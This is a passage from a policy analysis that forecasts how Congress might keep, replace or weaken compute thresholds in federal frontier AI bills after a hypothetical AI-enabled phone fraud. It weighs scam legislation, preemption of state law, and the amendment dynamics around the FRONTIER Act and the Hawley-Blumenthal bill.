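| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | $100 million in computing |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody | 10^26 FLOP |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Possibly the model's developer, if deceiving humans is enough | 10^25 FLOP for the pause |

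The scam bill, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists in its tracker of federal AI legislation, comes from Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican. A bipartisan bill with a fitting title would help a great deal in the week after a disaster. The June draft is also a useful precedent because it combined rules for large frontier developers with measures to deter AI fraud, including penalties for impersonating government officials (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The fraud provisions did not need to depend on a model's size.

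The first law would probably be about scams and payments, with no compute test. The threshold would be at risk later, when members began offering amendments to the frontier bill. One member might propose lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, and start-ups and open-weight companies would reasonably object that this would cover dozens of harmless models. Another might propose covering any model with abilities "equivalent" to a frontier model's, which would leave small developers to pay for the tests.

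The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee according to congressional records, would be the most tempting one to amend. Its limits on release already cover open-source systems, according to an unofficial copy on Congress.wiki, so with a threshold of 10^24 the developer of a mid-sized open model would have to satisfy the Energy Department before publishing the weights. That requirement would have applied to the model in the hypothetical, though government testers might not have looked for phone fraud. Lowering the threshold would also start a fight with the 70-odd companies that signed the July letter defending open weights, and they would unexpectedly end up supporting the 10^26 threshold.

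### The best case for each outcome, and its signs

The reasons to expect Congress to keep the threshold are mostly habit and convenience. The largest developers already work under 10^26 thresholds in state law, and the main frontier bills contain the same threshold or a near equivalent. Members who want to look tough on a fraud have easier ways to do it than rewriting the definition of a frontier developer. Even Sanders and Casar, who distrust the industry, used compute when they needed a rule that would work at once. If Congress passes a frontier law in the next few years, it will more likely than not include a FLOP figure. The clearest sign would be a committee text that still defines a frontier developer by FLOP and puts the scam rules in a separate title or bill.

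The case for replacing the compute threshold is stronger than it was in 2024. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already describe it as a law about companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Voters would probably accept that more easily than a threshold written as a power of ten. The bill also contains financial tests, so an amendment could just delete the compute test. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would instead regulate by capability, prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain safeguards exist.

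The fraud is a poor reason for an entity test, because a small developer with little money could have released the model. It is a better reason for a capability test, despite the burdens of such a test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could also lead Congress to replace the compute threshold, though more slowly, since Congress could approve a different definition that the Energy Secretary proposes by rule, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. Replacement would look likely if sponsors stopped mentioning large models in their speeches and a new draft defined what it covers by spending or by a list of dangerous abilities.

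Dropping the threshold would take a deliberate bargain in which the White House gets a federal override of state AI laws, Congress gets tough penalties for scams, and the frontier duties are removed to secure the president's signature. The override has some support. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". But Democrats will control both chambers, and their main sponsors want a federal floor that states can exceed. When the June draft proposed a three-year override, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and his group had already run adverts against the idea in Trahan's home state. Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling. An override clause in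 the fraud bill would be a sign of such a bargain, because a bill about scams doesn't need one.

The threshold could also stay in the statute but have no effect. This is fairly likely under a divided government, because both sides could claim to have won. The sponsors would keep their 10^26 threshold, and the White House would get an agency that doesn't have to use it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce can raise the threshold but not lower it, and a president who wants to encourage superintelligence would choose that official. Because training compute is rising, an increase to 10^27 after a few years could pass for a routine update. Members might also make the drafting error described earlier and rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk around impersonation, which would look like a natural response to the fraud.

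Few reporters would cover a weakening of the law that left the compute threshold's number unchanged. Signs of it would include requiring basic incident reports only from developers that meet both the compute test and a high revenue test, providing no budget for the office that receives the reports, or leaving a post vacant for a year.
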